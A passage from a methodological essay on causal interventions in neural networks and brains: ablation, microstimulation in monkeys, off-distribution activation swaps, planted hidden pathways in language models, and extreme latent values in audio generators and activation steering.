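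The measures of trees and doors should be equally sensitive. If a segmentation model detects only large doors, a door can shrink a lot without changing the score and then seem to vanish suddenly. To check for this, the researcher can paint out a fifth of the trees and a fifth of the doors in some pictures and see whether both scores fall by about 20%. Pass-or-fail scores are especially risky, as the example of the two shared resources shows.

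Choosing the units on one set of pictures and testing them on another matters here too, because chance alone can produce a crossed pattern. Suppose none of a layer's 512 units affects trees or doors, but random error gives the difference between each unit's two measured effects a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest difference in each direction will typically be about 6 points. If the researcher picks the units that seem most specific to trees and to doors, the pictures used to pick them will show a crossed pattern that is entirely due to chance. On new pictures, the expected differences are zero.

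For input latents, the researcher can hold each latent at its mean and measure how much each property still varies. In the rotated disc model, where w₁ and w₂ each affect both size and colour, the results would be:

| Held at its mean | Variance of size | Variance of colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| w₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| w₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (w₁ − w₂)/√2 | 0 | 1 |
| (w₁ + w₂)/√2 | 1 | 0 |

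Intervening on the two rotated directions produces a perfect dissociation, even though intervening on the single latents produces none. So finding no double dissociation between two latents is weak evidence that the model processes the two properties together.

### What a crossed result licenses

If the pattern for T and D holds under these controls, the researcher can reject the idea that trees and doors depend on one shared resource and differ only in how fragile they are. The researcher can also reasonably conclude that, at the strengths tested, T matters more for trees than D does, and D matters more for doors. The researcher can't yet say that the generator has a module for each, or that T represents trees, because each set might only supply steady input that one kind of object needs.

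The resampling test for a single ablation can also help here. The researcher replaces T's values in one picture with those from another picture, then does the same with D's values, then with both. If T specifies the trees and D the doors, the trees should move only when T changes and the doors only when D changes. If changing T also moves the doors, the two sets interact in a way that the ablations did not reveal.

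It would also help to ablate the rest of the layer, as Saha and colleagues did, to see how much the two objects share. The researcher should then try the procedure on two properties that must overlap, such as the presence of a door and of a wooden door. No intervention can remove all the doors and spare the wooden ones, so if the procedure yields a double dissociation there, its result for trees and doors can't be trusted either.

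## What stimulation shows

If stimulating a set of units makes a door appear in a picture, those units can produce doors, but the generator may ordinarily draw doors in another way. Ablation at least starts from a door that the generator drew in its usual way. Some experiments on monkeys come close to removing this doubt about stimulation, and others show how much can go wrong with the method.

### Adding motion to what a monkey sees

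In *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (1990), Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated MT, a brain area whose neurons each respond most strongly to one direction of motion. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such experiments, describes the design. Monkeys watched a patch of moving dots, judged the overall direction, and reported it by moving their eyes to one of two targets. They received a drink for correct answers. Some of the dots moved together and the rest moved at random, so the researchers could make the task harder by reducing the share that moved together. The researchers also recorded from the neurons at each stimulation site to find their preferred direction.

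When the researchers passed a weak current through the electrode, the monkeys chose that preferred direction more often. This effect can be expressed as an equivalent amount of motion. In a hypothetical example, a monkey without stimulation answers "up" in 50% of trials when all the dots move at random, and in 70% when 10% of the dots move up. If stimulation raises the 50% to 70%, it has the same effect as adding 10% upward motion. *Microstimulation in visual area MT* (Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues, 1992) describes displays in which the motion was barely strong enough to judge, so a small effect could change the answer.

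Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let the monkey decide when to answer. Stimulation sped up decisions for the preferred direction and slowed those for the opposite one. The current therefore affected the decision even when it didn't change the answer, much as extra motion on the screen would.

The case for MT also rests on the effects of damaging it and on a report by Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) that its neurons are sensitive enough to account for a monkey's accuracy. Stimulation alone would not have shown that the monkeys normally use MT for this task, and the effects of damage alone could have come from disturbing another area.

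Even so, the neurons' preferred direction doesn't fully predict the effect of stimulating them. Many MT neurons also respond to disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that indicates depth. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* reports stimulation at 102 sites in three monkeys, which only had to report direction. The current's effect on their judgements still depended on how strongly the neurons at a site were tuned to disparity.

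### Pictures that a monkey mistakes for stimulation

Stimulation can also produce much richer experiences than a bias towards "up". In 2012, Parvizi and colleagues reported that stimulating face-selective areas distorted the faces a patient was looking at. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2017 study by Schalk and colleagues of a 26-year-old man with 188 electrodes on his brain. Stimulating a face-selective region made him see faces on top of whatever he was looking at, and stimulating colour-selective sites made him see rainbows.

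These vivid reports come from single patients describing what they saw. In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024) developed a way to test what monkeys perceive during stimulation. They made neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, which responds to objects, sensitive to light and placed small lamps over that area. Each lamp activated about a cubic millimetre of cortex. Two monkeys learned to report whether a lamp had come on while they looked at a picture. The picture changed for 150 milliseconds in every trial, with or without stimulation, so the monkeys couldn't use that change to tell whether a lamp had come on.

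A program then searched for changes to the picture that the monkeys mistook for stimulation. It made variants of the most successful changes, tested those, and repeated the process. Each search took 14 to 20 working days and 30,000 to 50,000 trials. Over 32 searches at seven sites, the monkeys reported stimulation in an average of 70.2% of trials that showed the search's most successful picture without stimulation. With random changes, they reported it in roughly 3 to 6% of trials.

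The 70.2% is probably somewhat too high, because a search ended when a family of pictures passed 60%, which favours lucky runs. But the monkeys lost a reward whenever a picture fooled them, and repeated searches with the same picture and site converged on similar results. Stronger stimulation also led to larger changes in the winning pictures.

Shahbazi and colleagues found no obvious feature common to the winning pictures from a site, as there should be if the neurons there stood for one feature. They used an object-recognition program to list the objects that each winning picture added to the original. In one monkey, pictures shared none of these additions, whether they came from the same site or from different sites. In the other, pictures from the same site shared 7% of them, and pictures from different sites shared 10%. The effect of stimulation thus depended heavily on what the monkey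 was looking at. The monkeys were also worst at detecting stimulation when the screen was blank, which would be surprising if stimulation simply added a fixed object to the scene.

Only 3 of 20 winning pictures counted as natural. One natural-looking example showed a dog sticking out its tongue. Shahbazi and colleagues infer that stimulation usually forces the brain into states that viewing natural objects does not produce. This is plausible, but they could not record from the stimulated neurons to test it. Without recordings, they also could not check whether the neurons at a site preferred the features that stimulation added.

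Mehrer and colleagues tried to predict the effects of stimulation with a neural network whose units lie on a simulated sheet of cortex. They used the network to choose which sites to stimulate and which pictures to show in two monkeys. In the first experiment, its predictions correlated with the changes in each monkey's choices (0.58 and 0.53), but stimulation didn't shift the choices significantly in the intended direction overall. In the second, with one monkey, stimulation did shift the choices in that direction, but the correlation fell to 0.09. The researchers had too little time with good recordings to test randomly chosen sites and pictures, so it remains unclear how much the network helped.

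### Spread, synchrony and context

These experiments have three main confounds. The first is that a current does not stay where the researcher puts it. In the network of Mehrer and colleagues, the effect shrinks smoothly with distance d from the electrode, in proportion to

exp(−d/λ)

where λ grows with the current. At a distance of λ, 37% of the effect remains, and at 2λ, 14%. Real tissue may not be so orderly. Histed, Bonin and Reid (2009) found that a current directly activates a sparse population of neurons scattered through the cortex. A current can excite axons that pass near the electrode, and the cells they belong to may lie some way off. This is the stimulation counterpart of the fibres of passage that misled researchers who made lesions. Shahbazi and colleagues used light partly because it avoids this problem.

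The second confound is synchrony. Each pulse makes many neurons fire together, while in ordinary vision their timing varies. Suppose a later neuron fires only if at least 8 of its 10 inputs arrive within the same 5 milliseconds. If each input fires at random 20 times a second, it has a 10% chance of firing in any such window, and 8 or more inputs will coincide about once in four hours. If 20 pulses a second drive all the inputs together, the later neuron fires 20 times a second. Each input has the same average rate in both cases, so the stimulated inputs look normal by that measure even though their combination is unnatural.

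Third, stimulating the same tissue changed different pictures in different ways, just as the effect of Bau and colleagues' door units depended on their surroundings.

An artificial network avoids the first problem because a researcher can change one hidden unit without changing any others in its layer. A network without spikes also has no literal synchrony. But it still has the underlying problem that individually normal values can form an unnatural combination.

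### How swapping one value leaves the natural distribution

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose a layer has two hidden units and that its natural states fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre of the disc, let one natural state be (r, 0) and another (0, r). If a researcher takes the first value from the first state and the second value from the second, the result is (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

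√(r² + r²) = r√2

which is about 41% further out than any natural state, although each of the two values occurs naturally.

The proof shows only that some swaps leave the disc. If the researcher draws both states evenly from the disc, a swap has a 1/2 + 4/π² chance, or about 90.5%, of staying inside, so fewer than one swap in ten leaves the natural distribution. With hundreds of units that depend on one another, the share that leaves could be much higher.

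Grant and colleagues also prove which shapes of the set of natural states guarantee that swaps stay inside it. Swaps always do so if every unit is modular in Besserve and colleagues' sense, meaning that its values can occur with any values of the other units. If the set also has no holes or dents, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Input latents drawn independently from −1 to 1 fill such a box, so swapping their values never leaves it.

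In some of Beguš's networks, changing a single value in the code produces a code that never occurred in training. The network trained on repeated syllables, for example, received only [1, 0] and [0, 1]. Changing one value gives [0, 0] or [1, 1], so a researcher has to change both to stay within the training codes. In the whale network, changing one bit from 0 to 1 gives another code used in training.

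Methods that change hidden values often produce unnatural states. Grant and colleagues tested three common ones on language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing a layer's values with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search, which swaps values along learned directions. All three moved the states away from the natural distribution. Grant and colleagues also note that some researchers have multiplied features by as much as 15.

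### Harmless and pernicious departures

An intervention can put a model in an unnatural state without making the experiment misleading. Suppose the later layers use only the sum of two units. Adding 1 to the first unit and subtracting 1 from the second may create a pair of values that never normally occurs, but the sum stays the same, so the output does too. Grant and colleagues call this kind of departure harmless. They call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive in ordinary operation but affects the output under intervention.

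Whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim. The change in the example doesn't undermine a claim about what the later layers do as a whole, but it could easily mislead someone who wants to know how much the first unit contributes.

In one of their examples, an intervention can produce the expected answer through a hidden pathway. A small network has four hidden values, which feed three later units. It classifies an input as A if the sum of the three units is above zero and as B otherwise. The third unit adds the first two values, subtracts the other two, and outputs the result only if it is positive. A researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the A and B states, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the hidden values.

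| State | Four hidden values | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first case | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second case | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Altered B, first case | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Altered B, second case | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both interventions make the network classify the altered state as A. The first does so entirely through unit 3, which is zero in every natural state of either class. The second does so through unit 1, which also produces that answer naturally. Someone who looked only at the answers would count both interventions as evidence of how the network recognises A.

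A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, to the network, along with a context value that must normally exceed 1 for the network to output C. After the intervention in the first case, a context value of 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested the intervention only at lower context values would miss this effect.

### The subspace illusion

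Hidden pathways are a greater risk when a direction is found by search than when it is chosen in advance. In *Is this the subspace you are looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that swapping values along a single direction can produce the intended effect through a normally dormant pathway, which they called an interpretability illusion.

A network with three hidden units is enough to show how it works. Let x be 1 if a picture should contain a tree and −1 if it should not, and let

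h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

where a positive y produces a tree. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ never varies, so h₃ alone determines whether there is a tree. Take a run without a tree, (−1, 0, −1), and one with a tree, (1, 0, 1). Copying h₁ from the second run into the first changes nothing, because the output ignores it. Copying h₂ changes nothing either, because it is zero in both.

Copying the value along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally, (h₁ + h₂)/√2, changes the first run to (0, 1, −1), and y becomes 2 − 1 = 1, as in the run with a tree. The direction carries information about trees only because of h₁ and affects the output only because of h₂. The swap turns the difference in h₁ into a value of h₂ that never occurs naturally, while h₃, the genuine mechanism, still has its value for no tree.

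Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed how common such cases are in practice. Including an ignored unit in a direction does not necessarily make it misleading. In the same network, copying along (h₁ + h₃)/√2 changes (−1, 0, −1) to (1, 0, 1), which is a natural state. Half of this direction lies in h₁, which the output ignores, but the swap works by changing h₃ in the usual way. The first direction is misleading because it activates h₂, which is normally dormant. A researcher can detect this easily in a network of three units, but in a language model nobody knows in advance which pathways are dormant.

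### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by building the dormant pathways themselves. They used four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B) and two tasks. One task was to continue a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she", and the other was to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet".

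In each test, the researchers added 24 units to a later layer. Each unit switched on only if its input exceeded the highest value that input had reached on any of the test sentences, so the units had no effect on ordinary runs. After an intervention, the researchers could switch the units off. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had produced the right answer through the wrong mechanism. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations of model, task, layer and pathway.

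There were four kinds of planted pathway. "Silent" pathways wrote directly to the output through new units. "Hijack" pathways drove a single existing neuron, and "distributed" pathways drove 64. "In-range" pathways drove 128 neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unnatural, as in the synchronised inputs example.

The obvious way to detect a misleading success is to measure how far the altered state lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried this and also devised their own test, which reruns the intervention while keeping each monitored neuron in later layers within the range it covers in ordinary runs that give the same answer. If the answer depended on abnormal activity, the model's preference for it should shrink. Suppose the model favours "she" over "he" by 4 points after the intervention and by 0.5 points when the neurons are restricted,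 while its usual preference is 3 points. The preference has shrunk by 3.5 points, or about 1.17 times the usual preference. Liu and Chen treat any ratio above 1 as suspicious.

The table gives results for Pythia-6.9B on the "he" or "she" task. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen misleading success gets a higher score than a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural state | Restricting later neurons | Restricting them and their combinations |
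|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hijack | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Distributed | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| In-range | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

On this task, distance did worse than chance in every model. Misleading successes were closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. On the other task, this distance measure never scored above 0.62. Distance does not show which successes to distrust, but it can be useful for other purposes. In small artificial networks, Grant and colleagues found that directions that produced less natural states also transferred less well to new classes.

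Restricting the later neurons worked much better for the first three kinds of pathway, with scores from 0.82 to 1.00 across all models and tasks. This is partly by construction, because for silent pathways the restriction holds the planted units at zero, which is nearly how the researchers defined a misleading success.

The in-range pathways are a fairer test, and the method often failed on them, with scores from 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Liu and Chen also tried moving each layer's values towards combinations seen in similar ordinary runs. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on the "is" or "are" task in Qwen. But on the "he" or "she" task, the score was 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2, so the problem remains unsolved when every neuron looks normal by itself.

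### Searches find the shortcut

The experiments also support Makelov and colleagues' worry about searching for directions. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with the first three kinds of pathway, 81 to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task came mainly from the planted units. The search adjusts a direction until the model gives the right answers, and the planted pathways made this easy. On the "is" or "are" task, where the models have a stronger signal of their own, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen.

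They then barred the search from the main directions the model uses for the task. If those directions contained the whole genuine mechanism, the search should have failed, but it still succeeded in 8 to 26% of "he" or "she" cases. In GPT-2, each of these successes came mainly from planted pathways. A restricted search can therefore score highly without providing evidence of a genuine mechanism.

Penalising abnormal activity in later layers helped when the search could use any direction. In GPT-2, it reduced the share of successes due to planted pathways from almost 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. It did not help the restricted search, whose remaining successes still came almost entirely from the planted units.

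### How often this happens without planting

Planted pathways show what could go wrong. To estimate how often it does, Liu and Chen applied their test to the unmodified models, where the right answer is unknown. The test flagged at most 0.8% of successful ordinary interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models as suspicious. It flagged none of the 2,232 successes from the restricted search in Pythia-6.9B, even though that search succeeded in about a quarter to a third of attempts when one main direction was excluded. The most likely explanation is that the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions, which supports Wu and colleagues' side of the dispute.

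Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When it chose between "is" and "are", ordinary interventions produced no suspicious successes in the main comparison, but 49 of the restricted search's 154 successes were suspicious (about 32%). When the search excluded four main directions instead of one, 47 of 155 were (30%). All of these cases arose at the last word of the sentence, in one layer. The search succeeded in only 6% of attempts, so about 2% of attempts were suspicious successes. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because later layers might compensate for the restriction and make the answer seem more dependent on abnormal activity than it was.

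The low rates elsewhere don't rule out frequent misleading successes. In models with planted pathways, the same test flagged 80 to 94% of misleading successes of the first three kinds but at most 2.6% of the in-range kind. If 30% of the successes in an unmodified model used natural pathways of that kind, and the test caught 2.6% of them, it would flag about 0.8% of all successes, the highest rate that Liu and Chen saw with ordinary interventions. Their results are good evidence that single neurons rarely leave their normal range in these tasks, but they provide little evidence about unnatural combinations of values.

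### From language models to pictures and sounds

This worry doesn't apply to independent input latents set within their training range, because the program could have drawn any of those settings. It still applies to a whale code bit set to 12.5, which is outside that range.

Intervening on hidden units in image generators is more like intervening on language models. Bau and colleagues set each door unit to a value that was ordinary for that unit, but the combination of values may not have been ordinary. The score they used to choose the units also could not distinguish a door drawn in the usual way from one drawn through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen's results on searches are therefore a reason for caution, although choosing whole units leaves less room for a shortcut than adjusting a direction does.

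The rates probably don't carry over to images, because Liu and Chen studied choices between two words, where a small push can flip the answer. A door covers many pixels and has to fit its wall, so an accidental pathway seems less likely to produce a convincing one. Doors also didn't appear in the sky, which suggests that the later layers treated the inserted values much as they treat ordinary ones. But a door that fits doesn't prove this, because later layers could also turn an abnormal signal into something that looks natural.

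To apply the test directly to doors, researchers could first collect ordinary pictures with a door in a given place and record the range of each later unit's activity there. They would then activate the door units in that place while keeping each later unit within its recorded range. If the door still appeared, it would not depend on any single later unit leaving its normal range. To check combinations of units as well, they could copy all the door units' values from a picture that already has a door and compare the later layers' activity with that in similar ordinary pictures.

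Researchers would also need to know whether the test can detect a false door. They could find out by adding a pathway to the generator that can produce doors but stays inactive for every ordinary picture. The most informative version would keep every unit within its normal range, because the language-model test failed in that range.

Even if stimulating the units makes the usual later layers draw a door, this shows only that the units can start the process. To show that they normally do, researchers should apply the resampling test to pictures in which the generator drew a door without stimulation, replacing the units' values with those from similar pictures that have no door. If the units normally specify the door, it should disappear and leave a plausible wall.

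## Whether values outside the training range reveal or distort

A researcher who stimulates door units can keep each unit within its ordinary range, but a whale code bit set to 12.5 is 12.5 times the largest value it took in training. Beguš and colleagues argue that such settings "isolate and amplify the effect" that a latent already has within the training range. Isolating an effect means making it larger relative to the latent's other effects. Whether extreme values isolate or amplify an effect depends on how a network responds to inputs it never received in training.

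### How a network extends a response

WaveGAN's generator, like many image generators, consists mostly of rectified linear units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not, which amounts to max(0, total). If a researcher raises one latent, t, and holds every other input fixed, the network's response follows a straight line until some unit switches on or off. At that point the line has a kink and continues with a new slope. A finite network has a finite number of kinks, so past the last one the response is a single straight line,

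a + bt

which keeps rising or falling unless b is zero. In a WaveGAN, this describes each point of the waveform just before the final step, a tanh function that squeezes the waveform into the range from −1 to 1.

If no kink lies between the training range and the extreme value, the network keeps the slope it learned in training, so the extreme value amplifies the effect. A property that rises by 0.2 as the latent goes from 0 to 1 rises by 2.5 as it goes from 0 to 12.5. Beguš relied on something like this when he proposed that dependencies learned within the training interval extend beyond it. His first speech network supports this proposal, since he describes the loudness of its s as changing almost linearly with the latents he varied.

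But a kink can reverse an effect. Take

f(t) = t − 2 · max(0, t − 1)

Then f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and f(12.5) = 12.5 − 23 = −10.5. Increasing the latent from 0 to 1 raises the property by 1, and increasing it from 1 to 12.5 lowers the property by 11.5. Someone who tested only large values would conclude that the latent lowers the property, although it raised the property whenever it was 1 in training.

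If t is always 0 or 1 in training, the unit max(0, t − 1) always outputs zero, so its weight of −2 doesn't affect the training score and training cannot correct it. With a weight of 0, f(12.5) would be 12.5, and with a weight of +2 it would be 35.5, but all three networks would give the same outputs in training.

Real units also receive the noise latents, which makes such extreme cases rarer. If the noise adds between −1 and 1 to the total t − 1, the unit is active in about half the training runs with t = 1, so training adjusts its weight. Other units may still be inactive throughout training. If a unit's other inputs always contribute between −5 and −3, and t contributes 0.5t, the unit is off in every training run and switches on between t = 6 and t = 10. It is then a hidden pathway like those in the stimulation experiments. Even if each unit is active in some training runs, a dose of 12.5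 may switch on a set of units that were never all active together.

### Amplifying is not isolating

If the network responds linearly to a latent, raising the latent further amplifies all of its effects by the same factor. For example, if raising t by 1 adds 0.3 to one property and 0.1 to another, the first effect stays three times as large as the second however far t is raised. The linear response that would justify the claim about amplifying therefore cannot isolate one effect from the others. An effect can be isolated only if others level off while it keeps growing, which means that the network responds differently at high values of t than it did in training.

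A latent's primary effect, which Beguš and colleagues expect to dominate at high values, can also become smaller than a secondary effect there. Suppose setting a latent to t changes property P by 3 tanh(t) and property Q by 0.3t, measured on the same scale. P changes more at first, but its change levels off near 3, so Q changes more once t exceeds about 10.

| t | Change in P | Change in Q |
|---|---|---|
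| 1 | 2.28 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 12.5 | 3.00 | 3.75 |

At t = 1, the effect on P is more than seven times the effect on Q. A researcher who stops at t = 5 will name the latent after P, but one who continues to t = 12.5 will name it after Q. Extreme values favour properties that can keep growing, such as background noise, over properties that have a maximum, such as whether an s is present.

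The same arithmetic applies when two bits affect one property. Suppose bit A adds 3 tanh(t) clicks and bit B adds 0.3t. As t grows, A's effect levels off while B's keeps rising, so by the standard that Beguš and colleagues used, B encodes the number of clicks. Yet at t = 1, A adds about 2.3 clicks and B adds only 0.3.

### The whale bits on either side of 1

In the whale study, even the baseline value of −1 was never used for a code bit in training, and the sound generated there is close to noise. The average effects in the preprint by Beguš and colleagues roughly estimate how much each bit changes the number of clicks when it is set to values below and above 1.

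| Bit | Change from −1 to 1 | Change from 1 to 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.57 | −0.94 |
| 1 | +0.39 | +0.91 |
| 2 | +0.47 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.34 | −0.44 |
| 4 | +0.33 | −0.95 |

Four of the five bits change direction, much as f(t) does. Only bit 1 keeps adding clicks, which lends some support to the researchers' choice of that bit. The other bits may reverse because the network responds differently above 1, or because the rise below 1 comes entirely from leaving the noise at −1. In the second case, bits 0, 2 and 4 could already be removing clicks between 0 and 1, and the extreme values would only have enlarged that effect. Using +1 as the baseline doesn't show which explanation is right, because it moves each curve up or down without changing its shape.

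Noise is also a problem at high doses. Beguš and colleagues think it increases partly because training had not fully converged, but the final tanh step could contribute even in a fully trained network. Suppose a sound has a click with a height of 2 before that step and a stray peak with a height of 0.2. The tanh function turns these into 0.96 and 0.20. The click detector ignores peaks below 0.4 of the height of the largest click, so it counts one click. If a high dose makes both peaks five times as tall before the tanh step, their heights become 10 and 1. The tanh function turns these into 1.00 and 0.76, so the detector counts two clicks.

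The detector partly guards against mistaking noise for clicks by keeping only frequencies between 2 and 16 kHz and requiring clicks to be at least 40 milliseconds apart. Noise that affected every bit alike also couldn't explain why bit 1 adds clicks while the others remove them. However, the bits may become noisy at different rates or in different ways. Measuring the loudness between clicks for each bit at each dose would show whether bit 1 adds clicks or only peaks that the detector mistakes for clicks.

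The researchers' own checks exclude several other errors:

| Check | What it excludes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines of −1 and +1 | A result specific to one of these baselines | A response that changes above 1 |
| New noise vectors | Sampling error | A distortion that recurs in every sample |
| Other detector settings | A result specific to one setting | Noise that passes for clicks at all the settings |
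| Surrogate model | An effect that really comes from the noise latents | A distortion that the bit itself causes |
| Earlier point in training | A result specific to the stopping point | A distortion present at both points |
| Retrained network with six bits | An accident of one random start | A distortion common to networks of this design |

### Overdriven features in language models

Researchers also use extreme values to study language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues held sparse autoencoder features of Claude 3 Sonnet at multiples of their usual maximum. When they held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The feature was also active when the model read ordinary text about the bridge, which gave separate evidence of what the feature encoded.

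A more common method, called steering, adds a fixed direction to the model's hidden values, multiplied by a strength α. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses how the effect depends on α. The paper's direction is the average difference in hidden values between text that expresses a concept, such as joy, and text that does not. In its simplified model, steering multiplies the probability of each possible next word by exp(αM) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M is higher for words that are more likely in text about the concept than in other text. The table shows an invented example.

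| Strength α | "happy" (M = 1) | "ecstatic" (M = 2) | Other words (M = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 2% | 69% |
| 2 | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| 5 | 12% | 88% | Under 1% |

A weak push along the direction mainly raises the probability of "happy", while a strong one nearly always produces "ecstatic". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most words in their model rise and then fall as the strength α increases, and they observed the same pattern in real language models. A test at one large strength can therefore miss the words whose probabilities increase most at ordinary strengths.

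Some of their results support using extreme values. Even at a strength of 200, the most likely next words mostly fit the concept, such as "horrifying" and "destruction" for evil, and "algebra" and "geometric" for maths. The words for lying, which included "truth" and "spiritual", fit less closely. The fit was generally better when the researchers steered middle or late layers.

Very strong steering stops a language model's prompt from affecting its output. The model rescales its hidden values to a standard size, so a large enough addition leaves almost nothing of the original values. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output then depends only on the steering direction. In their experiments, models got worse at predicting ordinary text as steering grew stronger, whether positive or negative, until performance levelled off at a poor value.

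A similar loss of context could explain a result from the speech networks. Beguš set each code for a word to 2 instead of 1. One code produced "rag" in 98 of 100 sounds, while another produced "water" in 61 and "oily" in 26. He argues that values far beyond the training range make the output nearly categorical, revealing each code's underlying word. But the noise latents stay between −1 and 1 while the code grows. Suppose a unit's total is t + n, where t comes from the code and n, which is between −2 and 2, comes from the noise. At t = 1, the noise can switch the unit off, but at t = 12.5 it cannot. The sounds would then become more alike even if the network never learned to link that code to a single word. The resulting word may also differ from the one the code usually produces at 1. Beguš reports that more extreme values confirm the words he assigned to the codes, but he assigned them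 from sounds generated at 2, which is also outside the training range.

Recent studies agree that steering can damage text. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the average coherence score was 49.3 with steering and about 88 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that uniformly steering the model Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty or compassion made its text less coherent as the strength increased. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found that random sampling had inconsistent effects on degenerate text. It also found that the strength needed depends on the usual size of the hidden values, which varies between models and layers, so the same strength may be extreme in one layer and mild in another.

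Much of the damage may come from the size of the altered values rather than their direction. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that text becomes more repetitive and less fluent as steering grows stronger, and that a set of safeguards clearly helps. One safeguard restores the hidden values to their original length, but another penalises repetition directly, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to length. *Angular Steering* (2025) separates size from direction more cleanly because it rotates the hidden values, which leaves their length unchanged. The models mostly kept their accuracy on standard tests at every angle, although smaller models were more prone to losing accuracy at some angles. The whale researchers could similarly set bit 1 to 12.5 and rescale the first layer's values to their usual length. If the bit still added clicks, the size of the input would be a less likely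 explanation.

### Tests that would decide

The most direct test is to measure each latent's effect between 0 and 1 and compare it with the effect at extreme values, using the same noise vectors. If extreme values only amplify, each latent's effect should keep its sign, and the latents should rank in the same order. The reduplication network passes this test, because the extreme setting widened a difference that the training codes already produced. For the whale network to pass, changing bit 1 from 0 to 1 should add more clicks than changing any other bit. If 2,500 noise vectors are too few to detect any difference between the bits, their average effects on the number of clicks in ordinary generation must be very similar, and an extreme value has little to amplify.

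Full dose curves would show where the response changes, but researchers should plot them for individual noise vectors as well as on average. If the response for each noise vector stayed flat up to some dose and then rose, and those doses were spread evenly between 1 and 12.5, the average would be a smooth curve that hid the individual kinks. Researchers could also set randomly chosen noise latents to 12.5. If these changed the number of clicks as much as bit 1 does, bit 1's effect at that dose would not be evidence that it has a special role.

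Another test, which Leeb and colleagues developed for VAEs, is to encode the output again. The researcher sets the latents, decodes them into a picture, runs the encoder on that picture and compares the recovered latents with the original ones. If a latent was set to 5 and the encoder returns 2.8, it has encoded the picture as if it had been made with a value of about 2.8. A large discrepancy marks what Leeb and colleagues call a hole, a region of the latent space where the encoder does poorly at recovering the latents from the decoder's output.

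They summarise the effect of changing latent j on the recovered value of latent k as

Mⱼₖ² = ½ · E[(rₖ′ − rₖ)²]

where rₖ and rₖ′ are the recovered values before and after the change. The factor of ½ is there because two independent draws from a standard normal distribution have an average squared difference of 2. If the encoder recovers latent j perfectly, Mⱼⱼ is therefore 1, and if the change leaves no trace that the encoder can detect, it is 0. A large value of Mⱼₖ for a different latent k means that changing j also altered something that the encoder associates with k.

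When the true properties of the pictures are known, Leeb and colleagues also calculate a causal disentanglement score, which measures how far each latent's effects are concentrated on one property. Suppose one latent has effects of 0.8 on size and 0.2 on colour, and another has effects of 0.1 on size and 0.9 on colour. Adding each latent's largest effect gives 1.7 out of a total of 2, or 85%. They then rescale this figure so that the lowest possible score is 0. Calculating a similar percentage at each dose would directly test the claim about isolating. If the claim is right, the percentage should rise as the dose increases.

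In the whale network, Q could serve as the encoder. Its final step keeps every estimate between 0 and 1, so it could never return 12.5, but it could show whether raising bit 1 makes a sound resemble those from codes in which other bits are also 1. However, neither Q nor a VAE's encoder has been trained on extreme outputs, so their estimates may be wrong there too. It would help to train a second version of Q from a different random start, using only sounds from ordinary codes. If the two versions disagreed about the sounds at 12.5, neither estimate would be reliable.

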